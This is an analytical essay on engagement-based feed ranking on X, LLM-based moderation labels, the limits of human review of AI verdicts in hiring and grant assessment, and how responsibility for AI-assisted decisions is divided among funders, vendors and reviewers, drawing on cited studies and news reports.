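*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 806 American Twitter users conducted in February 2023. For each participant, the researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the engagement-based algorithm would have shown. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, including on whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

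The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings of the chronological tweets varied).

| Participants' rating | Difference |
| --- | --- |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| The same, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents afterwards | −0.17 |
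| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| The same, political tweets only | −0.18 |

People liked the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm selected slightly better overall than the ones they would have seen in chronological order, so engagement was of some use as a proxy for what they liked. But they liked the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological ones. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so the company could easily have counted it as a success.

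Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but contained about as much hostility towards the reader's opponents. The improvement came mainly from dropping tweets from those opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Asking people what they want is therefore not a neutral replacement for an editor's judgement, since some people want a feed that is hostile only to their opponents. However, each person's pool held only about twenty tweets, half of them already chosen for engagement, so polite tweets from the other side may have been scarce.

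The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and X has since changed its model and weights. More recent work has found similar results, though. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, surveyed 715 X users about 19 basic values and compared their answers with the posts in their feeds. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the "For You" feed than posts that fitted them, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). Users were also more likely to engage with content they disagreed with. A formula with a single weight for replies gives angry and grateful replies the same weight when ranking a post.

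A feed can also acquire a political slant. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023 (summarised in Nature Asia, 2026). The algorithmic feed showed more posts by conservatives and activists and fewer by traditional news outlets, and people assigned to it shifted towards conservative policy priorities. *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (Leibniz-HBI, 2026), a comment on the January 2026 code, suggests that X's owner, Elon Musk, no longer needs to have his views programmed in, because the model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform.

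This mechanism is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because the 2023 system still had many hand-written rules that might have caused the slant. If the mechanism is right, newspapers may have been demoted without anyone deciding to demote them. But somebody did decide to rank by engagement, and anyone who keeps that system after reading such results can be asked to defend keeping it.

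### Putting a norm into the ranking

A platform could also give an LLM a written description of what it wants less of and rank posts partly by the model's score. In a field experiment published in *Science*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used an LLM to score posts for partisan animosity, then used the scores to reorder people's feeds. A written norm can therefore affect a real feed, so platforms that rank by engagement alone have an alternative.

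Milli and colleagues tried something similar with their existing tweets. When users wanted two tweets equally, they ranked the one less hostile towards political opponents higher. This greatly reduced hostile content compared with both original feeds, without showing people more from their own side. They also had GPT-4 answer the survey questions about the tweets themselves, such as whether the author expressed hostility, and its answers gave the same overall pattern of results as the human readers' answers. That is encouraging for using LLMs to score posts, but similar averages can hide many disagreements about individual posts. GPT-4 also couldn't see the images or linked pages.

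It is harder to settle who may choose the norm. Even a norm like "less partisan animosity" can become controversial when the model has to score an angry but accurate post about a party leader who took bribes. Someone has to decide whether accuracy excuses the anger, and that decision affects what voters learn before an election. Researchers running an experiment choose the norm only for the participants and for a limited time, whereas a company that adopted it would impose it on all its users.

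There are at least two other possible sources of authority, the viewer and the law. Epstein and colleagues have built a browser extension that reorders a feed by the values its user has stated, although Epstein warns that it might produce feeds that only echo personal tastes. JOPR found a filter in X's code for Brazil's 2026 elections that removes certain posts from recommendations. A comment above the filter quotes the relevant statute, so Brazilians who dislike the filter know which law to campaign against. Viewers can consent only for themselves, and a norm meant to improve public debate affects other people too, so individual choice can't settle every case. A legislature has a better claim to decide for everyone, but it will often include the politicians whom the posts criticise.

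### LLMs as moderators

People looking for written norms in a feed most often look at moderation. An LLM receives a post along with the platform's policy, such as a ban on gore, and returns a label. Separate rules then turn the label into an action. In X's August code, these rules can show the post, put it behind a warning, or drop it. JOPR reports that 26 of the checks don't apply when a user follows the author, partly because some spam filters are meant to catch as much as possible, so they raise more false alarms. An innocent post can therefore disappear from recommendations while the author's followers still see it, which makes the mistake hard for the author to notice.

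According to Kumari in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, X uses Grok to predict whether posts break its rules but left these systems out of the August release. X says spammers and other bad actors could use the details to evade the rules. That worry is fair, but it is odd that outsiders can read the weights of a system whose criteria are mostly learned, but not the instructions for the one that is supposed to apply a written policy.

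The 2025 code that Bekavac and Mayer audited has the same gap. It can filter out posts that Grok has labelled as spam, gore, adult content or violence, and it refers to further labels such as "slop" and "low quality", but it defines none of these labels. "Slop" is plainly a judgement of merit, and a user who received that label could not find out why. A label's name is also not a reliable guide to what it covers. Bekavac and Mayer cite leaked files in which a "safety blocklist" for Muse, Meta's AI agent, includes the websites of the BBC, the Associated Press and the New York Times.

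They also cite research that finds LLM moderation error-prone, but they couldn't measure Grok's errors from the code. Measuring them would require the prompts, the label definitions and the model's performance on each label. A single accuracy figure for all labels wouldn't be enough, since a model could be excellent at spotting spam but poor at telling gore from war reporting.

X has begun to let some users see the labels on their accounts and posts through a page called "Under the Hood". The pilot covers a random selection of accounts that are at least a year old and have posted at least ten times in the previous month. An author who sees a label at least knows that it was applied, which is more than most rejected grant applicants learn about the score that eliminated them. To contest the label, she would also need its definition and an explanation of why her post met it.

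### Changing a weight, changing a policy

Ranking criteria are easier to dispute in a written policy than in an engagement ranking, provided that the platform publishes the text the model receives. People can argue about a sentence that defines hostility. They can also argue about a weight of 5 for replies, but most of the criteria in an engagement ranking are implicit in the predictions. Even a published policy can lose detail when it is converted into a prompt, and the model may interpret it in its own way.

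Ranking by written prompts also makes it easier to identify who is responsible, because somebody approved the wording. A company that ranks by engagement can reply that it only shows people what they respond to, and its critics then have to dispute the choice of proxy, which few users know exists. Hiding the prompts removes most of this difference. According to Slashdot, X has said that it will consider outsiders' changes to its ranking code, but X still decides which ones to accept, and nobody outside can propose a better definition of "low quality" without seeing the current one.

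Ranking weights and written policies are both quick to edit. X cut the weight of a reply by changing a number, and a moderation team can add "except in news reporting" to its ban on gore in a minute. But the policy change is easier to test before it takes effect. The team can run the old and new versions on the same thousand posts and read the ones whose labels changed. If war photographs are now allowed and no other labels have changed, the revision worked. A new weight for replies reorders every feed a little, so a small set of posts can't show whether the result is better. And if the model has learned that insults attract replies, there is no written instruction to delete, so the company has to retrain the model, lower the weight for all replies, including friendly ones, or add a written rule about insults.

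## What human reviewers do with a model's verdict

Vendors of AI evaluation systems commonly promise that a person makes the final decision. HireVue, for example, sells software that interviews job applicants and compares their answers with the job's requirements. Its representative Dina Taylor told USA TODAY, in an article that Money Talks News republished, that the AI brings up information so that a recruiter can decide, and doesn't classify answers as good or bad.

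How much human review protects an applicant depends on what the recruiter sees, can check and may change. Recruiters who use Connect Talent, Amazon's new hiring service, see assessment scores, interview transcripts and AI-written summaries, all without names. They can check a summary against the transcript. But Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote a Stanford study of AI hiring software, doubts that many recruiters look at applicants with low scores. If she is right, the recruiter only nominally decides on those applicants. In a survey by the recruiting company Greenhouse, only 21% of recruiters and hiring managers were "very confident" that their systems weren't filtering out qualified candidates.

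### How a verdict influences its reader

A recruiter who opens the file has still seen the model's verdict, which can influence their own judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites a study of live facial recognition in London, where police judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Selective adherence means following a machine's advice mainly when it fits what one already believed. Anchoring is the pull of a number on a later estimate, even if the number is plainly irrelevant. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman (1974), a number from a rigged wheel of fortune shifted people's guesses about how many members of the United Nations were African countries.

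Suppose a model gives a grant proposal four out of ten, and the programme officer would have given it eight after reading it alone. An officer with automation bias accepts the four despite a convincing methods section. An anchored officer decides the model was too harsh and gives the proposal six. If the cut-off is seven, the proposal fails either way, but in the funder's records the anchored officer appears to have disagreed with the model and used independent judgement.

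Selective adherence can be even harder to spot. Suppose the model wrongly rejects 20 applicants from famous universities and 20 from little-known ones, and the officer reinstates 15 from the famous universities and 5 from the others. Correcting half of the model's mistakes looks like a good record, but the officer has also introduced a bias that the model didn't have, which a funder would miss if it counted only overrides.

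### Predictions about teachers

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias and selective adherence in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants had to make a decision about teachers, and received a prediction of the teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some participants learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

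Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. However, this comparison does not show whether they gave both advisers too much weight. If they did, replacing the expert with an algorithm would do no extra harm, but a human check on either would still be weak.

The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again it made no significant difference whether the adviser was an algorithm or a person. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, which tested civil servants. The researchers ran it shortly after a national scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefits fraud, and they suggest that the scandal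 had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the experiment can't isolate the cause because the civil servants also differed from the earlier participants in training and experience. If the scandal is the explanation, officials could become less alert as they forget about it.

### Biased advice about equal candidates

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied hiring decisions by 528 American adults recruited online. In each scenario, participants read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the scenario. All four were men, and a separate group of raters judged them similarly qualified. The fifth candidate had worked in a different occupation, so picking him meant that the participant wasn't paying attention.

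Each participant did the task once without advice and three times with recommendations that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers set these recommendations themselves to control how strongly they favoured one group. The moderate bias either matched the average preference for White candidates that the researchers had measured in three language models, or reversed it. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant picked more White than non-White candidates.

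| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One candidate from each group | 49% | 54% |
| White candidates about three-quarters of the time | 75% | 70% |
| Non-White candidates about three-quarters of the time | 25% | 23% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

People's choices were statistically indistinguishable from the model's recommendations when its bias was moderate, and deviated slightly when the bias was extreme. People followed the bias whichever group it favoured, which matters because several models in Castleman and colleagues' tests were biased against White men. An employer can't assume that its recruiters will correct a model's bias in either direction.

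*AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a Brookings Institution commentary, concludes that people cannot adequately identify and mitigate AI biases. The experiment doesn't quite support so strong a claim. The four real candidates were about equally good, so the AI's recommendation was nearly the only thing that distinguished them, and following it was a reasonable way to break a tie. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so nobody had to choose between its advice and clear evidence against it. Each participant also saw only three sets of recommendations, which is very little evidence for detecting a pattern. The instructions didn't mention bias. Participants learned only that the researchers wanted to compare AI recommendations with human ones and see whether they made decisions more efficient.

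Still, close calls between similar candidates are common in hiring, and recruiters may well get no better instructions than the participants did. The experiment probably overstates how well human reviewers perform. The researchers excluded the 15% of the original 2,300 trials in which participants picked the unqualified candidate, but lapses in concentration affect real hiring decisions too.

Participants' opinions of the AI's advice did not reliably predict how much it influenced them. Those who called the recommendations unimportant shifted their choices by 4 percentage points on average when the AI strongly favoured the stereotypical group for the job, but by 49 points when it strongly favoured the other group. Participants who rated the recommendations as poor also followed them in some conditions. These comparisons are exploratory, but they suggest that employers shouldn't rely on recruiters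 who say they ignore the AI's advice.

Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take a test of unconscious associations between race and status before the task. This seemed to increase selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype by about 13%, though none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Hiring experience made no detectable difference, but few online participants are likely to screen CVs for a living.

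### When overruling makes things worse

How often reviewers disagree with a model is a poor measure of how well they review. A disagreement helps only if the reviewer is right, and there is good evidence that reviewers often aren't.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. Managers could still hire against the test's recommendations. Among managers with similar applicant pools, those who appeared to do so more often ended up with workers who left sooner. The researchers checked output per hour where firms recorded it, and consider it unlikely that these managers were giving up some tenure for more productive workers. They think managers made exceptions partly because they were biased or mistaken,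 not only because they had information the test didn't capture.

Green found that US judges frequently overrode algorithmic recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same risk score. In one of the few cases he cites with a better outcome, staff at a child-welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

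Hoffman and colleagues' result is strong evidence against giving managers unlimited discretion to overrule a test that predicts how long employees will stay. It is weaker evidence about grant proposals, because a funder has no similar outcome to validate its model against. The result also comes from comparing managers with each other, so it doesn't imply that every exception was a bad one.

The harm done by a mistaken override also varies. A manager who wrongly overrules a job test hires someone who may soon leave. The reviewers who reinstated proposals at the "la Caixa" Foundation only sent them on to peer review, so any weak ones would have taken up a few hours of experts' time. It therefore seems sensible to let reviewers reinstate a case easily when another assessment follows, and to ask for stronger reasons when the override is final.

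### Oversight as a reason to adopt a system

Green argues more broadly that requiring human oversight can make matters worse by legitimising a bad system. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents about government algorithms. Some restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, which an agency can get around by having someone approve each output. Others emphasise that officials keep their discretion, although officials often use it badly. Seven call for "meaningful" involvement, which usually means that the official can disagree with the algorithm, understands it and considers all the relevant information. Green argues that there is little evidence that people can do this reliably. In some studies, explanations made people trust incorrect recommendations more.

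An agency that trusts human review of an algorithm has less reason to ask whether the algorithm should be used at all. Green's example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided that the score did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence, and that if it may change one, the judge's discretion doesn't remove the worry about the score's quality. One could answer that a score can be one consideration among several, altering some sentences without determining any. To rely on that answer, the court would have had to defend the score's influence, but it argued that the score had made no difference.

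Requiring human review also lets an institution describe the same system in two ways. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision when justifying it, then called it a mere "second opinion" when the public objected. If something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the official nearest to the decision.

Green would keep a human involved, but he proposes that an agency should have to justify in writing why an algorithm belongs in a decision, provide evidence that its form of oversight works, and obtain public approval before using the algorithm. Much of his own evidence concerns predictions that researchers can compare with later events, so it is harder to see how an agency would show that oversight of evaluative judgements works. A funder could plant some wrong verdicts among the real ones and count how many its officers catch, or have a second group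 read the same files without the scores.

### Interviews by AI, decisions by people

A field experiment on job interviews appears to support a more optimistic view. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned applicants for customer-service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters made the hiring decision in both cases. Applicants interviewed by the AI were more likely to receive a job offer, start work and stay through their first month.

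This doesn't contradict the experiments on biased advice, because the recruiters evaluated applicants' answers to the AI's questions and could form a view without an AI's "recommended" label to follow or resist. On the scale of delegation, this AI gathers material, while the simulated AI in Wilson and colleagues' study gives advice.

A machine collected the information and people combined it, which is nearly the opposite of the division of labour Dawes recommended. This may have succeeded partly because an AI interviewer covers the same topics with everyone, whereas a tired human may forget to ask about shift work. The recruiter then has better evidence to weigh.

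The AI still has some influence on the verdict because it decides when to ask a follow-up question, and an applicant who never gets the chance to explain a gap in their work history will look worse on paper. The results come from customer-service hiring, where retention is a useful measure of success, and may not carry over to choosing a professor. An employer that adds a score to each transcript gives up much of what distinguished this design. HireVue's product both conducts interviews and compares the answers with the job's requirements, so the experiment supports only part of what the product does.

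### Better reviewers, worse panels

Institutions often have several people judge the same case because they expect them to notice different things. In *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* (2021), Andreas Fügener and colleagues studied how AI advice affects this variety in an image classification task. People who received advice became more accurate individually, but their answers also became more alike, so combining several people's answers helped less.

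The arithmetic is easiest to see with a panel of three. Suppose each reviewer is right 70% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and the majority decides. The panel is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

Now suppose the funder shows all three reviewers the verdict of a model that is right 75% of the time, and they always follow it. Each reviewer's accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, but the panel's falls from 78.4% to 75%, because all three votes now match the model's verdict. If the model instead replaces one reviewer and the other two don't see its verdict, the panel's accuracy rises from 78.4% to 80.5%, assuming the model's mistakes are independent of theirs.

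Real reviewers share some blind spots and rarely follow a model every time, so the actual differences would be smaller. But a funder that tests the model by measuring each reviewer's accuracy would still draw the wrong conclusion about its panel. Calling a judgement "right" also oversimplifies a standard such as excellence. When two panel members disagree because one cares more about originality and the other about rigour, neither has made an error that the model could correct.

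### Seventy-two seconds per file

In 2025 Green told the Financial Times that human overseers have many cases to review and little time, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). He was discussing decisions to ban Gmail accounts, but people who review decisions about grants and jobs face similar pressures.

Suppose one officer has six hours a day to confirm or overrule 300 recommended rejections, an average of 72 seconds per case. If reading a file properly takes 15 minutes, the officer could read 24 files, or 8% of the total, and would have no time for the other 276.

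A more realistic officer puts their name on all 300 rejections but glances at most of the recommendations for 30 seconds each, which leaves time to read 14 files in full. If 20 of the rejections are wrong and the officer picks the 14 files at random, they will read about one of the 20 on average. If the glances help the officer pick files that are three times as likely to contain a mistake, they will read about three.

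Reading everything would take 75 hours, or the working time of between 12 and 13 officers, which may be roughly the number the institution employed before it bought the system. Green adds that evaluating an algorithm's prediction can be harder than making one's own, so a thorough check might take even longer than the original task. The savings that justify the system therefore come mostly from reading less, and an institution that advertises both these savings and careful human review of every case should explain how it achieves both.

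Rules about overriding can make the pressure worse. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override. If this takes ten minutes, an officer with 72 seconds per file could review about eight other cases in the same time, while agreeing takes one click. For that officer, the rule mainly discourages disagreement. It could be useful where staff tend to overrule a good system for bad reasons, as the managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study apparently did.

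### Reviews that can change the outcome

To correct a wrong rejection, a reviewer has to open the underlying file, recognise the mistake and overrule the model. Suppose the reviewer opens 30% of the wrongly rejected files, recognises the mistake in 60% of those, and overrules the model 80% of the time when they do. The review then corrects 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 14%, of the wrong rejections. Giving the reviewer full authority, so that they overrule every mistake they recognise, raises this only to 18%. Having them open every file instead raises it to 48%.

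To check a model's verdict against the source evidence, reviewers need access to that evidence and enough time to read it. Participants in the résumé experiment had every CV in front of them and still followed the recommendations, so access isn't sufficient, at least in close cases. Wilson and colleagues gave every participant four minutes, so their experiment doesn't show whether ten would have helped. Institutions can cut time more easily than access, and these experiments offer little help in deciding how much time is enough.

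Reviewers need a defined task to recognise a mistake. An officer told to "check whether this rejection is fair" has very little to look for, but one told to "find the applicant's plan for losing the industrial partner, and say whether the model's summary describes it correctly" can answer from the file. Telling people to be careful has a poor record. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. Whether narrower questions work better for grants or hiring remains largely untested.

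Authority to overrule is the condition with the most real-world evidence, because judges and many other officials already have it. Their record suggests that it is necessary but does little good without the other conditions. The authority must also exist in practice, because an officer who can technically change a verdict may soon stop doing so if a manager asks about every change.

The most promising condition is that reviewers form their own verdict before they see the model's. Green cites two studies in which asking people for a preliminary decision improved the combined judgement of people and algorithms. Reviewers who decide first have no score to anchor on, and the institution gets a record of what they thought before the model could influence them. But those studies did not test LLM verdicts on grant proposals, and reviewers might still change their minds too readily once they see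 the score.

Having an officer score a proposal before seeing the model's score takes the most time, since the officer must read the proposal first. A funder could do this for 20 of the day's 300 proposals, chosen at random, which would take five hours, and reduce the officer's other work to match. The officer would score each proposal, then see the model's score and record any change. If the two scores differed by three points or more, a second officer who had seen neither would read the proposal. After a month of 20 working days, the funder would have 400 independent judgements and could measure how often the officers and the model disagreed, and how often officers who disagreed then moved their scores toward the model's.

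## How responsibility is divided between institution, vendor and reviewer

In November 2026, while the Estonian Research Council was testing AI on grant proposals, Mari Moora of the University of Tartu asked who would be responsible for the assessments. The council's director, Kristiina Tõnnisson, told ERR News that this was only a trial run for an experiment. The council was having AI assess projects that experts had already evaluated so that it could compare the two sets of assessments. It used only projects whose leaders had checked that nobody on their team objected. It had considered building its own system, but chose large language models, used in what Tõnnisson called closed environments, because it concluded that models developed for Estonia did considerably worse. She expected the trial to show which criteria AI handles badly, and hoped for first conclusions before Christmas.

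She addresses several of Moora's worries in her reply but doesn't say who would be responsible. Nobody has to be yet, since the trial doesn't decide anyone's funding. But the council has a reason to go further, because each Estonian proposal gets three reviewers, which Tõnnisson says takes enormous resources, according to ERR Novaator's *Euroopa tippgrantide sõel tiheneb, Eesti kaalub teadlastele lisatuge*. Research funders are also discussing whether to ask for fewer expert reviews per application. If a model replaced one of the three reviewers, the council would have to answer Moora's question about who is responsible, and part of the answer would concern a company that trained the model and has never seen the council's criteria.

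### Accountable to whom?

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum that can question the actor and impose consequences, such as a manager, a court, a parliament or a professional body. Saying who is accountable therefore also requires saying to whom. A vendor may have to answer to a funder under their contract, for example, but owe the rejected applicant no explanation.

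*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) surveys definitions from several fields and reports one common account of the accountability process. The actor gives the forum information about what it did, the two debate it, and the forum reaches a judgement and decides on any sanction. A rejection email that contains only a score gives very little of the information the first phase calls for.

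They also cite Patricia Day and Rudolf Klein, who trace managerial accountability to auditing an estate's books and political accountability to officials who had to persuade a public assembly. An auditor checks the books against clear standards, while members of an assembly may disagree about what counts as good conduct. A funder can account for rejecting a late proposal by producing the timestamp. To account for a low excellence score, it has to persuade someone who may have a different idea of excellence, and a log of the model's outputs won't persuade them.

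Oversight and appeals bodies have begun to examine the use of AI in grant review. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry after a Polish company complained that the experts who assessed its bid for EU funding had used outside AI systems in a way that made the evaluation unfair. The Brussels Times' *EU Ombudsman probes risks of AI use in funding proposals evaluation* reports that she asked the European Commission and its agency what rules apply to such experts and whether they must disclose their use of AI. In Croatia, the national science foundation's appeals committee reported a justified suspicion that reviewers had used AI to write their reviews, according to srednja.hr's *'Packa' znanstvenicima koji ocjenjuju projekte*. It also found that some reviewers' average scores still differed by six or more points after the reviewers had tried to reconcile them, and it recommended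 an additional review in such cases.

In both cases, individual reviewers were suspected of using AI. An institution that doesn't ask its reviewers whether they use AI may be relying on a vendor's system in its decisions without knowing it.

### One rejection, five contributors

Suppose the project on AI-driven news in a language with few speakers goes to the imagined funder of "excellent and feasible research". A staff member prompts the model for a feasibility score from one to ten but doesn't define feasibility. The model treats it as readiness and gives the project a four because the team has no dataset or partner yet. The cut-off is five, and a programme officer approves the rejection along with 299 others that day.

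| Who | What they controlled | What they knew | Who can question them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The board, which set the standard | The words "excellent and feasible" | That people read the words differently, but nothing about this proposal | The government and, on legal points, a court |
| The staff member who wrote the prompt | Whether to define "feasible" | The wording, but not how the model would read it | A manager, and applicants if the funder publishes the prompt |
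| The vendor, which trained the model | What the model associates with feasibility | Its own tests and training data, but not this call | The funder, as far as the contract allows |
| The head of programme, who chose the cut-off | How many proposals the panel would read | The panel's capacity, but not how many good proposals scored below five | The board |
| The officer who approved the result | Whether to reinstate the proposal | The score and summary, and the proposal only if they opened it | A manager, and the applicant if the funder allows appeals |

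All five can offer a truthful defence. The board never asked for readiness. The staff member used the board's word. The vendor sold a tool that gives scores and had no say in what happened to a proposal that scored four. The head of programme applied the same cut-off to everyone, and the officer had 72 seconds. Yet a robustness rubric, a cut-off of four or a careful reading by the officer could each have kept the proposal under consideration.

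Each party's share of responsibility also depends on how much the funder specifies. If the staff member had written out the readiness rubric and the model had followed it, the funder alone would have chosen to reward readiness. Because the funder left "feasible" undefined, the vendor's training had more influence over the result, although the vendor may never have considered what the word means in a grant call.

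So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He would look at what each person contributed and whether they can plead ignorance or compulsion. He thought it a mistake to put all the blame on whoever is at the top, or to spread it over the whole organisation.

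On this approach, the officer has a fairly good excuse, because someone else set the workload. The head of programme's excuse is weaker, because although they didn't know how many good proposals would score below five, they could have run the model on old proposals first. The Estonian trial and the retrospective one that Innovate UK describes affect responsibility as well as accuracy, because a funder that has measured how many past winners its system would remove can no longer claim ignorance.

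### Where the discretion went

Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described an earlier version of this shift in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), using Dutch student grants and traffic fines. Caseworkers once decided such cases individually. Later they filled in on-screen forms that guided their decisions, and eventually the computer handled most cases from start to finish. The discretion caseworkers lost went largely to the system designers, because they had to turn the law into code.

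The staff member who writes a funder's prompt is a system designer in this sense. One sentence in the prompt affects 1,000 proposals, whereas a reviewer who misreads "feasible" affects perhaps ten. But most appeals procedures deal with individual cases, so they send the applicant to the officer, who had the least discretion of anyone at the funder. An applicant who wants to dispute the meaning of "feasible" needs an appeals body that can question the prompt.

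UKRI has announced plans to let programme directors and the leads of individual funding opportunities choose assessment approaches that suit each call. This at least ties the choice to an identifiable role. It also means that an applicant who is rejected twice may have to ask different people different questions.

If nobody can reach the designers, the officer tends to get the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that a human operator can similarly protect a technology's reputation by taking the blame for a failure they had little control over. One of Elish's cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected, and public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on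 the automation that had left them unprepared to take over.

The crumple zone comparison fits an officer who approves 300 rejections in a day. It would fit less well if the officer had time to open the file, saw that the model's summary left out the team's plan for collecting data, and approved the rejection anyway. Whether someone is a crumple zone depends on the time, information and authority they had, so the funder needs to record those as well as who clicked "approve".

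### Is anyone responsible for what the model learned?

A more radical worry is that some errors are nobody's fault. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict what it will do. The makers and operators of a learning machine can't always do this. When they can't, blaming them would be unjust, but there is no one else to blame. Matthias was mainly thinking of machines that keep learning while in use. A funder's LLM may stay the same from one proposal to the next, but neither the vendor nor the funder could have predicted that it would read "feasible" as "ready" for this project.

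Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that our practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to deal with new technologies. Others accept that a gap can open and try to close it. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) propose designing each system so that its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and at least one person involved in its design or use understands both what it can do and their own responsibility for it. Maximilian Kiener (2022) suggests that people can voluntarily take on a duty to answer for an AI's harms, even if they aren't to blame for them.

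For institutional decisions, the gap seems narrower than Matthias's argument suggests. A funder can predict that its model will undervalue some good proposals, even if it can't predict which ones. It also chose to act on the scores when it could have had people read the proposals. It is therefore fair to ask what the funder did about the errors it should have expected. If it ran a trial, audited the rejections and offered appeals, and the model still made a mistake that nobody could have foreseen, there may be no one to blame. But the applicant probably cares most about getting the proposal reconsidered, and the funder can do that without blaming anyone.

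Cranefield and Oren distinguish several remedies that can follow a failure, including redress, sanctions, compensation and a guarantee that it won't happen again. CRANE's new review, reported by Times Higher Education, is redress for the applicants. CRANE could offer it without first settling who had decided to let AI reject half the proposals, but it would need to know that to prevent a repeat.

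It makes sense for the institution to answer to applicants for the whole decision, including the vendor's part, and then to sort out internally who should have done what. McMahon took a similar position when she refused to let the US government shift responsibility for the humanities terminations to ChatGPT. Whether a vendor can also be liable in court is a separate, legal question.

### A framework for public bodies

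In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) blame design decisions for most of these problems. They use the term "ethics sink" for a responsibility gap that people overlook because they mistake something for a moral agent. An example would be an official saying "the AI rejected it" as if that settled who was responsible.

They argue that an AI system can't take over responsibility because accountability relies on people's lasting aversion to losses such as those of their job or freedom. Someone can program a system to respond to penalties, but can just as easily remove that response or wipe the memory behind it. Deleting a faulty model may be sensible, but they compare treating this as punishment to holding a fly responsible by swatting it. They also think modern AI systems are too general and too involved in an organisation's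 procedures to be simply tools. They compare AI to muscles and ligaments because it makes an organisation more capable but shouldn't decide its direction.

Their framework has three requirements. A public body should maintain clear and just lines of human accountability. The people who use a system should be able to verify that it works correctly. The body should introduce AI only where this doesn't weaken its legitimacy (faithfully carrying out what elected representatives decided) or its stewardship (the long-term stability it provides).

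The funder in the example could easily meet the first requirement by naming an owner for the prompt and for the cut-off, and making one manager responsible for what the vendor supplies. Schmitz and Bryson add that a line of responsibility is just only if the people in it have real discretion as well as something to lose. The officer had something to lose but no real discretion, so the funder would have to give them fewer files or stop treating their approval as a safeguard.

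Verification is harder. Schmitz and Bryson argue that people can check a system by its inputs and outputs without understanding its inner workings. In their example, a system highlights the points on which two documents disagree, and a person reads the documents to see whether it found them. In the same way, the officer could check the model's claim that the team has no dataset. But the officer can't check whether four is the correct feasibility score, because the funder never decided what "feasible" means. Schmitz and Bryson say that verification will stay possible as long as bureaucracies have inputs and outputs that people can read. That seems too optimistic for evaluative judgements, because a person can read "4/10" and still have no way to tell whether it is right.

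One could read the framework as ruling out all AI scores for excellence or feasibility. A milder reading would allow them if the funder wrote a rubric detailed enough for a person to check each item against the proposal. That person could then verify that the score follows the rubric, and the board would have to defend the rubric itself.

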